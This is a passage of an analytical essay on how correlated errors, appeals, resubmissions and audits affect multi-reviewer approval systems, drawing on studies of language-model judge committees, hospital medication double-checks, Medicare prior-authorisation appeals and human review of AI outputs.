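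These results assume that preparation only disguises applicants' faults. If it makes applicants better, as when a learner practises for a driving test, the agency wants them to prepare for everything together. It then does best to give the tests in a random order that applicants never learn, and to set them at the true standards, provided that the two requirements are different enough (in the model, their boundaries must meet at an angle of at least 30 degrees). An agency deciding whether to announce its tests in advance therefore has to know whether applicants will use the time to improve or to disguise their faults.

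## Reviewers who make the same mistakes

An applicant who disguises an item's faults well may fool every reviewer. The formulas for series and parallel review don't account for this, because they assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. Reviewers' errors are correlated when they occur on the same items more often than independent errors would.

Engineers face the same problem with backup equipment. Suppose that either of two pumps can cool a plant and that each fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 times. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a flood, both fail about 11 times in 10,000. With a third pump exposed to the same floods, all three would still fail together about 10 times in 10,000. Engineers call this kind of shared failure a common-cause failure.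 One happened at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, when a tsunami knocked out nearly all of the emergency diesel generators.

Reviewers may make the same mistake because they rely on the same evidence, as NASA's managers did before both shuttle accidents. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a framework for finding risks in companies' systems of AI agents, lists the risk of "false corroboration", in which several agents seem to confirm a claim that they all took from one source. Reviewers with the same training may also overlook the same problems, and a reviewer who knows an earlier verdict may go along with it.

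Some items are also hard for everyone. Suppose that half of the bad items have obvious faults, which reviewers always notice, and the other half have subtle faults, which each reviewer misses 40% of the time. A single reviewer still approves 20% of bad items overall. Two reviewers in series approve 16% of the subtle ones, which makes 8 of the 100 bad items instead of the 4 expected if all bad items were equally hard to catch. This happens even if the reviewers have different training, use different evidence and never communicate.

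### When the second reviewer copies the first

Suppose the second of two reviewers in series copies the first on half of the items, chosen at random, and judges the rest independently. If the first approves a bad item, the second approves it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The pair therefore approves 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of bad items, compared with 4% if the reviewers were independent. The pair also rejects 14.5% of good items instead of 19%.

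Copying therefore makes the second veto stop fewer bad items and fewer good ones. An independent second reviewer stops 16 more bad items and 81 more good ones, while one who copies half the time stops 8 and about 40. Because both numbers halve, the veto is still worthwhile if reviews are free and a false approval costs more than 5.1 times as much as a false rejection. If each review costs a tenth as much as a false rejection, copying raises that threshold from 10.3 to 15.4, because the organisation pays for 830 extra reviews and gets half the effect.

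Reviewers may also agree too often on only one kind of item. A skilful forger, for instance, makes bad items that fool everyone but has no effect on good ones. The results for two reviewers in series are:

| Items on which the reviewers share a verdict | False rejections | False approvals | Second veto pays if the cost ratio is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 171 | 4 | 5.1 |
| Half of all items | 131 | 12 | 5.1 |
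| Half of the bad items | 171 | 12 | 10.1 |
| Half of the good items | 131 | 4 | 2.5 |

When reviewers make the same mistakes on bad items, the second veto prevents half as many false approvals but causes just as many false rejections. The ratio of the harm from a false approval to the harm from a false rejection must therefore be twice as high to justify the second veto. An organisation needs to know how often its reviewers agree on bad items, which their overall agreement rate doesn't show.

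If each reviewer approves items of one kind with probability p, and their verdicts on those items have correlation r, the chance that both approve is p² + r × p(1 − p). In the example, r is 0.5. In parallel review, correlation lowers the chance that at least one approves by r × p(1 − p). If r is 0.5 for all items, two reviewers in parallel make about 50 false rejections and 28 false approvals, compared with 9 and 36 if their verdicts were independent.

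Adding more reviewers does not remove the mistakes they share. If all the reviewers share a single verdict on half of the items, four in series make about 10 false approvals and 200 false rejections, compared with 0.2 and 310 if they are independent. With this much overlap, false approvals never fall below 10, however many vetoes are added.

Shared mistakes can also change the best approval threshold. With three independent reviewers, requiring all three to approve is better than requiring two if the cost ratio is above 22.8. If the three share a verdict on half of the bad items, that figure doubles to 45.6. The reviewers then disagree less often about bad items, so an item with two approvals and one rejection is more likely to be good. But unanimous approval is less reassuring, because the items that all three approve include 63 good ones for each bad one, instead of 820.

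### Committees of AI agents

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, by Haifeng Li and Mo Hai, measures these effects in language models. They asked 28 models to approve or reject items whose correct answers were known. Twenty were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and eight were models from different providers that they reached online, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. There were four tasks:

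| Task | Items | Bad items |
|---|---|---|
| Checking facts | 400 claims, each with evidence | The evidence refutes the claim |
| Checking mathematics | 400 solutions to school problems | Half contain a planted arithmetic error |
| Reviewing code | 357 short programs | 157 contain a planted bug |
| Judging truthfulness | 400 answers to questions | The answer is a plausible misconception |

Each model judged every item four times, which produced 174,384 votes. To measure correlation, Li and Hai assumed that a model gives each item a hidden score and approves it if the score passes a cut-off. For open-weight models from different families, the average correlation between hidden scores was about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. The yes/no votes are less correlated than the scores. If the usual reviewers' hidden scores had these correlations, their votes would have correlations of about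 0.31 on good items and 0.37 on bad ones. Two in series would then make about 146 false rejections and 10 false approvals, compared with 171 and 4 if they were independent.

The median correlation between a model's repeated judgements was 1.00, and taking the majority of three hardly reduced its errors. Even a vote among many different models may reduce errors only to a limited extent. If each reviewer approves 20% of bad items and their hidden scores have a correlation of 0.6, an infinitely large committee that decides by majority still approves about 14% of them. In the experiment, committees of 25 models did somewhat better than committees of three on three of the tasks, but slightly worse on mathematics.

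Li and Hai then used half of the items to choose approval thresholds for committees of three to nine agents, and tested them on the other half. They measured loss as the percentage of good items rejected plus β times the percentage of bad items approved. They varied β, the measure of how bad the pool is and how much false approvals matter, from 0.25 to 4. In the running example, this corresponds to cost ratios from 2.25 to 36. Majority rule gave an average loss of 60.3. Choosing the threshold as if errors were independent reduced it to 52.5, and taking the correlations into account reduced it to 50.8.

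The two calculations gave different thresholds in 41% of cases, yet four-fifths of the total improvement came from choosing a threshold to suit the costs instead of defaulting to a majority. So an organisation that knows its reviewers' error rates and its cost ratio can get most of the benefit before measuring any correlations. The correlations matter more for predicting how many mistakes a committee will make. Predictions that included them explained 97% of the variation in loss, compared with 84% for predictions that assumed independence.

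Correlated errors can even make unanimous approval weaker evidence that an item is good than approval by all but one reviewer. This happens in one of the paper's theoretical examples, where nine reviewers each approve 75% of good items and 25% of bad ones, and their errors are more strongly correlated on the bad ones. When most of the reviewers wrongly approve a bad item, the rest tend to approve it too.

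These measurements come from four benchmarks, and the models in the main experiment had to answer in one word, without reasoning first. When Li and Hai let them reason, correlations on bad items fell among open-weight models on three of the tasks but did not clearly change on mathematics. They found no clear change among the eight online models, but they could measure this on only two tasks, and not very precisely. Reasoning may make some models' mistakes less alike, but the evidence is weakest for the most capable ones.

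### Nine votes worth two

Other studies measure the correlation between reviewers' mistakes instead of between hidden scores, so their figures are not comparable with 0.58 and 0.60. They often convert this correlation into an effective number of reviewers, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of reviewers and r is the average correlation between two reviewers' mistakes. Two reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.3 independent ones.

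In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model (71.8%) and far below the 94% that Kohli calculated for independent judges with the same error rates. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent.

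The correct answer in this test was the one that most of 100 people gave. Many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of the "mistakes" may be reasonable disagreements with the crowd. But the effective number was also about 2 on a second kind of task with clearer answers. By the same measure, ten people's answers were worth between four and six independent ones. Kohli simulated these groups of ten by drawing answers at random from the crowd, so their errors were correlated only because some sentences were hard for everyone.

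Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Accurate models shared more errors than inaccurate ones, even when different companies had made them.

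Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in newer models that judged which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and their effective number was only 1.4 independent judges. This does not make them worse than less accurate judges whose errors are more independent. Hossain and colleagues point out that the effective number measures lost information and does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

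Majority voting can also reject a correct answer that one model has found. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but their majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. An organisation needs questions with known answers to find out which model is best, but may then do better relying on that model than giving every model an equal vote.

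Checking how confident models are may not reveal the mistakes they share. In a small exploratory test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answer to a difficult science question, and that each tended to keep giving that answer when asked repeatedly.

### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have long required two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent check, the second nurse works without knowing what the first one found. In a "primed" check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by holding up a syringe and saying how much insulin it contains.

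In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) sent observers to watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital in Sydney. Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of these doses, but only 36 (1.0%) received one. Another 3,296 (92.5%) received a primed check, and the rest received an incomplete check or none.

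Where the policy required a double check, the odds of an error were 11% lower with one than without, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The study found no clear benefit from these checks, nearly all of which were primed, though a moderate benefit is still possible. The observers saw too few independent checks to show whether those work better. Where double-checking was optional, the odds of an error were 29% lower when nurses chose to do it. Nurses may be able to tell when a check is worthwhile, or the doses they chose to check may have differed in other ways.

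Earlier research does not settle the question either. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found 13 studies, three of them of good quality. One found fewer errors with double-checking, another found no association, and the third reported only how often nurses did the checks. According to a NursingCenter summary (2019), none of the 13 compared error rates under independent and primed checks.

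The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American patient-safety organisation, is more optimistic. Its *Independent Double Checks* cites studies in which checks caught up to 95% of errors, and calculates that such a check would cut a 10% error rate to 0.5%. But the 95% figures come from checks on the dispensing of medicines, where researchers had planted some of the errors, and may not apply to a busy ward. Westbrook and colleagues dispute that the evidence justifies ISMP's confidence.

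Simulations show that a second nurse can help but that two nurses still miss many errors. In the randomised trial by Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, single checks caught 9% of dosing errors and double checks caught 33%. Two nurses who each caught 9% independently would together catch only 17%, so this trial gives no sign that the nurses shared mistakes, but it involved only 43 pairs. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, the double check could still have caught 29 errors, but all of them reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the two nurses checked the step that was wrong and passed it.

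Nurses have reasons for not checking independently. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, nurses used primed checks to get the two required signatures when they were short of time and staff. One nurse saw no point in repeating the whole process for a dose that had not changed for three shifts: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That reasoning is sound for most doses, but a second signature given on that basis adds little to the first.

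### Making reviewers less alike

The simplest remedy is blinding, which means hiding the first verdict until the second reviewer has decided. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* recommends that the second nurse compare the prepared dose with the original order before looking at the first nurse's check. In the running example, if the second reviewer in series would otherwise copy the first verdict half the time, blinding cuts false approvals from 12 to 4 but raises false rejections from 131 to 171, so it reduces harm only if the cost ratio is above 5.1. Below that ratio, the organisation should remove the second veto.

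Blinding can't correct mistakes that come from shared evidence. ISMP distinguishes slips by one person, such as a miscalculated dose, from errors caused by the surroundings, such as a confusing label. A second person will rarely make the same slip but may well misread the same label. ISMP considers barcode scanning more reliable than a second person's check for confirming the drug, dose and patient, since similar packaging doesn't affect the scan.

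Giving reviewers different things to check can also help. ISMP describes how the prescriber, the computer system, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists might all check a cancer patient's body surface area, which determines the dose, while nobody checks whether the treatment is due that day. Having one of these people check the treatment date instead would be better than adding another calculation. Specific instructions can help too. In one simulation that ISMP cites, the second nurse caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that told the nurse to verify the patient's identity.

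Using AI models from different companies is not enough to prevent reviewers from making the same mistakes. Kohli found that models from the same company were only slightly more correlated than models from different ones, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, except for one unstable method that did better on one dataset and worse on another.

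Mixing strong and weak models is more promising. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% on their own. On a second dataset, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed group did best.

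A somewhat worse reviewer can be the better choice if their mistakes differ from the first reviewer's. At a cost ratio of 20, a second reviewer in series who copies the first reviewer half the time brings total harm to about 371. An independent reviewer who is worse on both good and bad items, approving 85% of the good ones and 25% of the bad ones, brings it to about 312. But replacing the copier with the much weaker reviewer who approves 70% of good items and 40% of bad ones would raise harm to 493, slightly more than with no second reviewer.

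To make such choices, an organisation has to measure shared mistakes on items whose true quality it knows. A low average correlation doesn't show that the majority is reliable. When Hossain and colleagues simulated mistakes that only a subgroup of judges shared, the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 even as the majority became less reliable. Bad items may also be too rare for an accurate measurement. In the running example, thoroughly checking all 1,000 items would find only about 20 bad ones that the first reviewer had approved, too few to tell how often the second reviewer approves them too. Planting known bad items among the real ones, as the pharmacy researchers did, takes less work, as long as the planted faults resemble real ones.

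## Appeals, resubmission and other one-sided reviews

Most organisations learn what their reviewers get wrong from the people they turn down, who often appeal, rather than by planting bad items as a test. Such an appeal is a one-sided review, because the second reviewer sees only items that the first one rejected.

An appeal can correct a false rejection but not a false approval, because people don't appeal approvals they wanted. Appeals usually add some false approvals, because some bad items are appealed too and the second reviewer may approve them. If every rejected item went to an equally good, independent reviewer, the result would be parallel review, with 9 false rejections and 36 false approvals in the running example instead of 90 and 20.

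### Who appeals

In practice, only some people appeal. Suppose that half of those with good items do so after a rejection, but only a tenth of those with bad items. The second reviewer then sees 45 good items and 8 bad ones, and approves 40.5 of the good ones and 1.6 of the bad ones. False rejections fall from 10% of good items to 5.5%, and false approvals rise from 20% of bad items to 21.6%. Other patterns of appeal give very different results:

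| Who appeals after a rejection | Appeals | Share that succeed | False rejections | False approvals | Appeals reduce harm if the cost ratio is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | – | 90 | 20 | – |
| Half of the good, a tenth of the bad | 53 | 79% | 49.5 | 21.6 | 25.3 |
| Everyone | 170 | 57% | 9 | 36 | 5.1 |
| A tenth of the good, half of the bad | 49 | 33% | 81.9 | 28 | 1.0 |

When people with good items are five times as likely to appeal as people with bad ones, appeals are worthwhile at cost ratios up to five times as high as if everyone appealed. At a cost ratio of 20, reviewing every rejected item again would raise total harm from 490 to 729, while reviewing only the 53 appealed items would lower it to about 482.

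The legal economist Steven Shavell used this kind of selection to justify appeals courts. In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, Shavell (1995) argued that litigants have information about whether a court has made a mistake, and that an appeals process uses this information. The process is cheap because the higher court hears only some of the cases, so it may be better than spending more to make every trial accurate. Shavell also used the argument to explain why disappointed litigants, and not the higher court, decide whether to reopen a case.

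The cost of appealing can screen out many bad items, just as the cost of applying can. If people know whether their items are good or bad, and appealing costs half of what approval is worth, only those with good items will appeal. There would then be 9 false rejections and still 20 false approvals, which is better than parallel review however the two errors are weighted.

This can fail in several ways. If the burden of appealing exceeds 90% of the value of approval, nobody appeals. People who don't know they can appeal, or don't know the reviewer made a mistake, don't appeal even when it is easy. People with bad items may also have more at stake. If approval is worth five times as much to them as to people with good items, a burden equal to half the value of approval for people with good items is only a tenth of its value for people with bad ones. People with bad items then appeal all 80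 of their rejections, and false approvals rise to 36.

Selection can undermine itself in appeals, as it can in first applications, because a second reviewer who expects only good items may approve every appeal without reading it. Shavell's model avoids this problem by assuming that appeals judges consider only what happened at the trial and infer nothing from the appeal itself. Edward Schwartz criticised that assumption in *A Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, and Shavell defended it in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process* (1996). An organisation could make the assumption more realistic by mixing appeals with new items so that the second reviewer can't tell them apart.

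Appeals also affect how the first reviewer decides. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) argues that the threat of an appeal improves judges' decisions, and that it costs little if judges can foresee which decisions would be appealed and avoid them. But when only rejections can be appealed, a reviewer can also approve more items, including bad ones, to avoid being overruled. Some reviewers may instead take less care because they expect an appeal to correct their mistakes.

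Courts can limit the cost of appeals by reviewing them briefly before agreeing to a full hearing. Shavell (2010) concluded in *On the Design of the Appeals Process* that this preliminary step is best for appeals with a middling chance of success, while those with a better chance should go straight to a full hearing and those with a poor chance should not go ahead.

### What a reversal rate measures

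Health insurance in the United States provides some of the best figures on appeals. Private insurers run Medicare Advantage, a version of the government's Medicare programme, for a fixed payment per member. Nearly all members need the insurer's permission, called prior authorisation, before certain treatments. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests (7.7%) that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers at least partly overturned 80.7% of those.

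About four-fifths of appeals succeeded, but the share of all denials that were mistakes could be anywhere from 9.3% to 97.8%, even if the insurers decided every appeal correctly. This is because successful appeals account for 9.3% of denials, and nobody appealed another 88.5%. In the running example with selective appeals, 79% of appeals succeed, although only 53% of all rejections are mistakes. Among the rejections that nobody appeals, 38% are mistakes.

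Finding the error rate of all rejections requires examining a random sample of them. The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services did this for denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Its report, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), estimates from reviews by coding experts and physicians that 13% of the denied requests for prior authorisation met Medicare's coverage rules. By contrast, insurers had overturned about 75% of the denials that people appealed between 2014 and 2016.

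Appeals corrected few of the mistaken denials in the sample. Only 3% of all denials were both contrary to the coverage rules and reversed by the insurer within three months, which left more than three-quarters of the mistakes uncorrected. Insurers had reversed every mistaken denial in the sample that somebody appealed, but most people who received one did not appeal.

The 13% figure is uncertain because the experts could judge only from the records that insurers gave them, and because they had to interpret the rules. Some insurers had applied their own clinical criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan, and the government's guidance did not make clear when this was allowed.

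A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the first reviewer misread the evidence. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked documents the insurer needed. The denial was still a false rejection if the patient was entitled to the treatment, but a clearer form might do more than a better reviewer to prevent the next one.

Reversal rates also vary greatly between types of care. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* found that people appealed 18% of denied requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024, and that insurers overturned 95% of the denials appealed. The reversal rate was 43% for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals, according to MedCity News (2026).

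A high reversal rate may result from a careful appeals stage. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials of non-urgent requests in 2025, compared with 43% for plans on the federal marketplace created by the Affordable Care Act. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The HHS inspector general has suggested that this gives insurers a reason to examine appeals closely, which may explain part of the difference. The 67% is not directly comparable with the 80.7% for 2024, which covers more insurers and includes urgent requests.

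None of these figures measures how many approvals were mistakes. Medicare Advantage insurers denied about 5% of requests in 2018. If 13% of such denials were mistaken, the insurers wrongly denied about 0.65% of all requests. If only 2% of their approvals were for treatments that patients did not need, they would have wrongly approved about 1.9% of all requests, roughly three times as many, and hardly anyone would have appealed those approvals.

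Some systems allow appeals against both rejections and approvals. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets people complain if an online platform removes their post, and lets people who reported a post complain if the platform leaves it up. If leaving a post up counts as approval, the second kind of complaint can correct a false approval. But it covers only posts that somebody reported, so the share of complaints that succeed does not measure the platform's overall rate of false approvals or false rejections.

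### When only refusals need a human

An organisation can also review rejections without waiting for an appeal. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a trial of this kind in six states. In the trial, called WISeR, private companies use AI and other technology to help decide whether traditional Medicare should cover treatments that CMS considers vulnerable to fraud and waste, such as implanted nerve stimulators.

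CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires a company to have a clinician review a request before refusing it on medical grounds. It does not require this for approvals, although it advises companies to use both technology and clinicians to process requests. If a company lets its software approve requests alone, the software and the clinician are in parallel, because either can approve a request but it takes both to refuse one.

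With 900 good requests, 100 bad ones and the usual error rates, the clinician would correct 81 of the software's false rejections but add 16 false approvals. Nobody would check the 20 bad requests the software approved. A clinician who often just accepts the software's verdict would correct fewer false rejections.

Confirming only refusals makes sense if denying a patient a useful treatment is much worse than paying for a useless one. In this example, the clinician's review reduces harm at any cost ratio below 5.1. But CMS chose these treatments because it expected many bad requests. If half the requests were bad, the review would reduce harm only at a cost ratio below about 0.6.

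The way CMS pays the companies has the opposite effect. They receive a share of the savings from the requests they refuse, adjusted for quality. A company loses its payment for a refusal if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and it is approved, or if Medicare pays the claim after an appeal. Companies therefore have a reason to avoid refusals that somebody is likely to contest, but they earn as much from a mistaken refusal that nobody contests as from a correct one.

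The requirement for a clinician has not prevented complaints. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records of the trial. Writing for the group in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) says the records show widespread delays and denials, along with reports of harm to patients. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that between January and March CMS confronted four of the six companies about problems such as backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials. These accounts show that there were problems, but they don't give the share of denials that were mistaken.

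California also protects patients mainly against refusals. *California SB 1120* (2024) bars AI from using medical necessity as grounds to "deny, delay, or modify" care. Only a doctor or another qualified health professional may do so. The law also mentions approvals by an insurer's ordinary staff, but it does not require a health professional to make them.

It is less clear whether AI may approve a treatment alone. The law also reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians, which could include a decision that a treatment is necessary. The California Department of Insurance's guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), repeats this requirement without settling the question. An earlier version of the bill, the California Legislature's *CA SB1120*, would have required a doctor to supervise AI tools that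 informed decisions to approve, modify or deny a request. LexBlog reports that legislators removed that clause over concerns that it was ambiguous.

### Trying again

Instead of appealing, people can often submit the same item again. WISeR allows unlimited resubmissions. Even a strict procedure can let through many bad items if applicants can keep trying. Two of the usual reviewers in series approve a bad item 4% of the time, but if the item is submitted ten times and each attempt is independent, the chance that they approve it at least once is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%.

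If everyone resubmits until they succeed or run out of attempts, the results for the 1,000 items are:

| Attempts allowed | False rejections | False approvals | Last attempt reduces harm if the cost ratio is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 171 | 4 | – |
| 2 | 32 | 8 | 36 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 1.4 |
| 10 | Almost none | 34 | Almost 0 |

The second attempt helps as much as the second pair of reviewers in the earlier example. By the fourth attempt, nearly all remaining items are bad. At a cost ratio of 20, the organisation should therefore allow one resubmission but not two. It could also tell reviewers how many times an item has been rejected. Each rejection by such a pair divides the odds that an item is good by about five, so an item on its third attempt needs much stronger evidence than a new one.

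These figures assume that each attempt is independent and that the item stays the same. If the same reviewer sees the same evidence, a second attempt may achieve little. The AI models in Li and Hai's study usually repeated their own verdicts. But applicants can change their items between attempts. WISeR companies have to explain each refusal in detail. This helps a doctor who left out a test result, but it also helps someone who wants to learn what to write to get approved next time.

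AI developers use a related method when they ask a model for new answers until one passes an automatic check. Suppose a model's answers are right 30% of the time, and the check passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. On the first attempt, 27% of tasks get a right answer that passes, 14% get a wrong answer that passes, and 59% get no passing answer. With unlimited attempts, every task eventually gets an answer that passes. If all the tasks are equally difficult, 66% of those answers are right, the same share as among answers that pass on the first attempt.

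The result is worse if some tasks are too difficult for the model. Suppose its answers are right 60% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half. The first attempt gives the same results as before. With unlimited attempts, the check eventually accepts a wrong answer for every impossible task, and only 44% of the accepted answers are right. If accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, stopping after two attempts is best.

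Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined this problem in *Inference Scaling fLaws*, a 2024 study of models that write computer programs. The programs had to pass a set of tests, but the tests did not cover every case, so some faulty programs passed. Weaker models produced more of these false approvals, so no number of attempts would let them match the accuracy of a sufficiently strong model's single attempt. When a faulty program was worse than no program, the best number of attempts could be fewer than ten.

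### Auditing approvals

An audit that samples approved items has the opposite effect of an appeal. It can correct false approvals but not false rejections, and it usually adds some false rejections. If an equally good, independent auditor checked every approval and could reverse it, the result would be series review, with 171 false rejections and 4 false approvals.

WISeR includes audits of this kind. Doctors and suppliers can become exempt from review if they submit at least ten requests during an assessment period and the company approves at least 90% of them. The company can then ask for the records behind no more than ten of their claims a year. If it finds that a treatment was not medically necessary, Medicare takes back the payment. If a tenth of an exempt doctor's claims were bad, even an auditor who never made mistakes would find no bad claims in a random sample of ten about 35% of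 the time.

Audits of a small sample correct few mistakes directly. If the usual auditor checks a tenth of the 830 approved items, the sample contains on average 81 good items and 2 bad ones. The auditor reverses about 8 of the good ones and 1.6 of the bad ones, so false approvals fall only from 20 to 18.4. The audit may do more good by discouraging people from submitting bad items, since they might not keep what they gain.

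An audit can also estimate how many approvals are mistakes, provided the estimate corrects for the auditor's own errors. In the example, the auditor objects to 11.7% of the sampled approvals, although only 2.4% are bad. If the organisation knows that the auditor objects to 10% of good items and 80% of bad ones, it can recover the true figure by subtracting 10 percentage points from 11.7% and dividing by 0.7, the difference between the two rates. A sample of 83 is too small for a precise estimate, since about 12% of such samples would contain no bad items. Finding rare false approvals therefore takes either a much larger random sample or one that concentrates on the approvals most likely to be wrong, with the estimate adjusted for the uneven sampling.

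## Several human reviewers over AI outputs

When an AI writes a payment instruction, a letter to a patient or a change to a program, people often have to approve it before it takes effect. Anyone who can stop the output is another reviewer in series. How much a second human approver helps depends on how often the AI is wrong.

### How good the AI is

When 100 of an AI's 1,000 outputs are bad, a second veto by a person with the usual error rates reduces harm if the cost ratio is above 5.1, as in the running example. If the AI improves until only 10 outputs are bad, the second person stops 89 good outputs and 1.6 bad ones, and the threshold rises to about 56. Each human veto reduces harm only if the cost ratio is above the figure in this table:

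| Share of outputs that are bad | First human veto | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 5.1 | 22.8 |
| 1% | 12.4 | 56 | 251 |
| 0.1% | 125 | 562 | 2,529 |

When 1% of outputs are wrong and each review costs a tenth as much as a false rejection, a second veto is worthwhile only if a false approval costs at least about 112 times as much as a false rejection. That is double the threshold when reviews are free. The same AI may get 10% of its outputs wrong on one task and 0.1% on another, so requiring two approvals for every output will probably be wasteful on some tasks.

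Screening the outputs first with a separate AI checker has much the same effect as using a better AI. If the checker has the usual error rates and makes its mistakes independently, the first human reviewer is effectively the second reviewer.

### Rare but very large harms

The cost ratio can also rise as the AI improves, because people tend to entrust a more reliable AI with more important work. A few disastrous outputs can dominate the average. Suppose that 1% of outputs are bad. Of these, 99% do as much harm as five false rejections, and 1% do as much as 10,000. The average cost ratio is then about 105, which justifies a second veto if reviews are free.

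An organisation would hardly learn this from experience, because most of the time the second reviewer would seem only to reject good work. Only one output in 10,000 is disastrous, and a single reviewer stops four in five of those. An organisation that handles 1,000 outputs a week would approve a disastrous one about every 50 weeks with a single reviewer and about every five years with two.

If people can tell which outputs could be disastrous, it is better to require a second veto only for those. Suppose all the disastrous outputs are among the 5% that move large sums or delete data. For 1,000 outputs, total harm is 309 with one reviewer, 230 with a second veto on everything, and 153 with a second veto on only those 50 outputs. The selective veto gives nearly all the protection but adds about 4 false rejections instead of 89.

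### When people stop expecting mistakes

These figures assume that people notice bad outputs equally well however rare they are, but research on visual search suggests that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets people missed was four times as high when 1% of bags contained one as when half did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, it also affects trained radiologists and airport screeners, and has proved hard to reduce. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that targets in those jobs are rarer than in most experiments, appearing in well below 1% of cases.

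The effect can strengthen the case for a second veto. Suppose that reviewers who rarely see a bad output relax their standard until they approve 40% of bad outputs instead of 20%. If their evidence is as good as before and follows the usual bell curves, they also approve about 97% of good outputs. With 10 bad outputs in 1,000, two such reviewers in series make 60 false rejections and 1.6 false approvals, while one reviewer with the usual standard makes 99 and 2. Adding the second relaxed reviewer reduces harm if a false approval is more than about 12 times as harmful as a false rejection, compared with 56 times under the usual standard.

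A second reviewer helps only if they add independent evidence. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier test of seven ways to help people find rare targets. Having two people search together did not increase detection. The only method that did was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, and this also caused more false alarms.

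Majority votes can also fail to help when bad items are rare, because each reviewer may then miss most of them. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling items missed more targets when targets were rare. Pooling more judgements usually reduced the misses, but not in a condition where 10% of items were targets and individuals missed more than half of them. Giving each reviewer a veto would still help there, because if each independently approves 60% of bad items, two in series approve only 36%.

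Reviewers of written AI outputs can miss just as much. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. Two such physicians in series would let through about half of the bad messages, even if their mistakes were independent.

### Two readers for one mammogram

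Breast-screening programmes have tried several of these arrangements on very large numbers of women. Here too, an all-clear counts as approval, so the readers are in series if either one alone can recall a woman for more tests.

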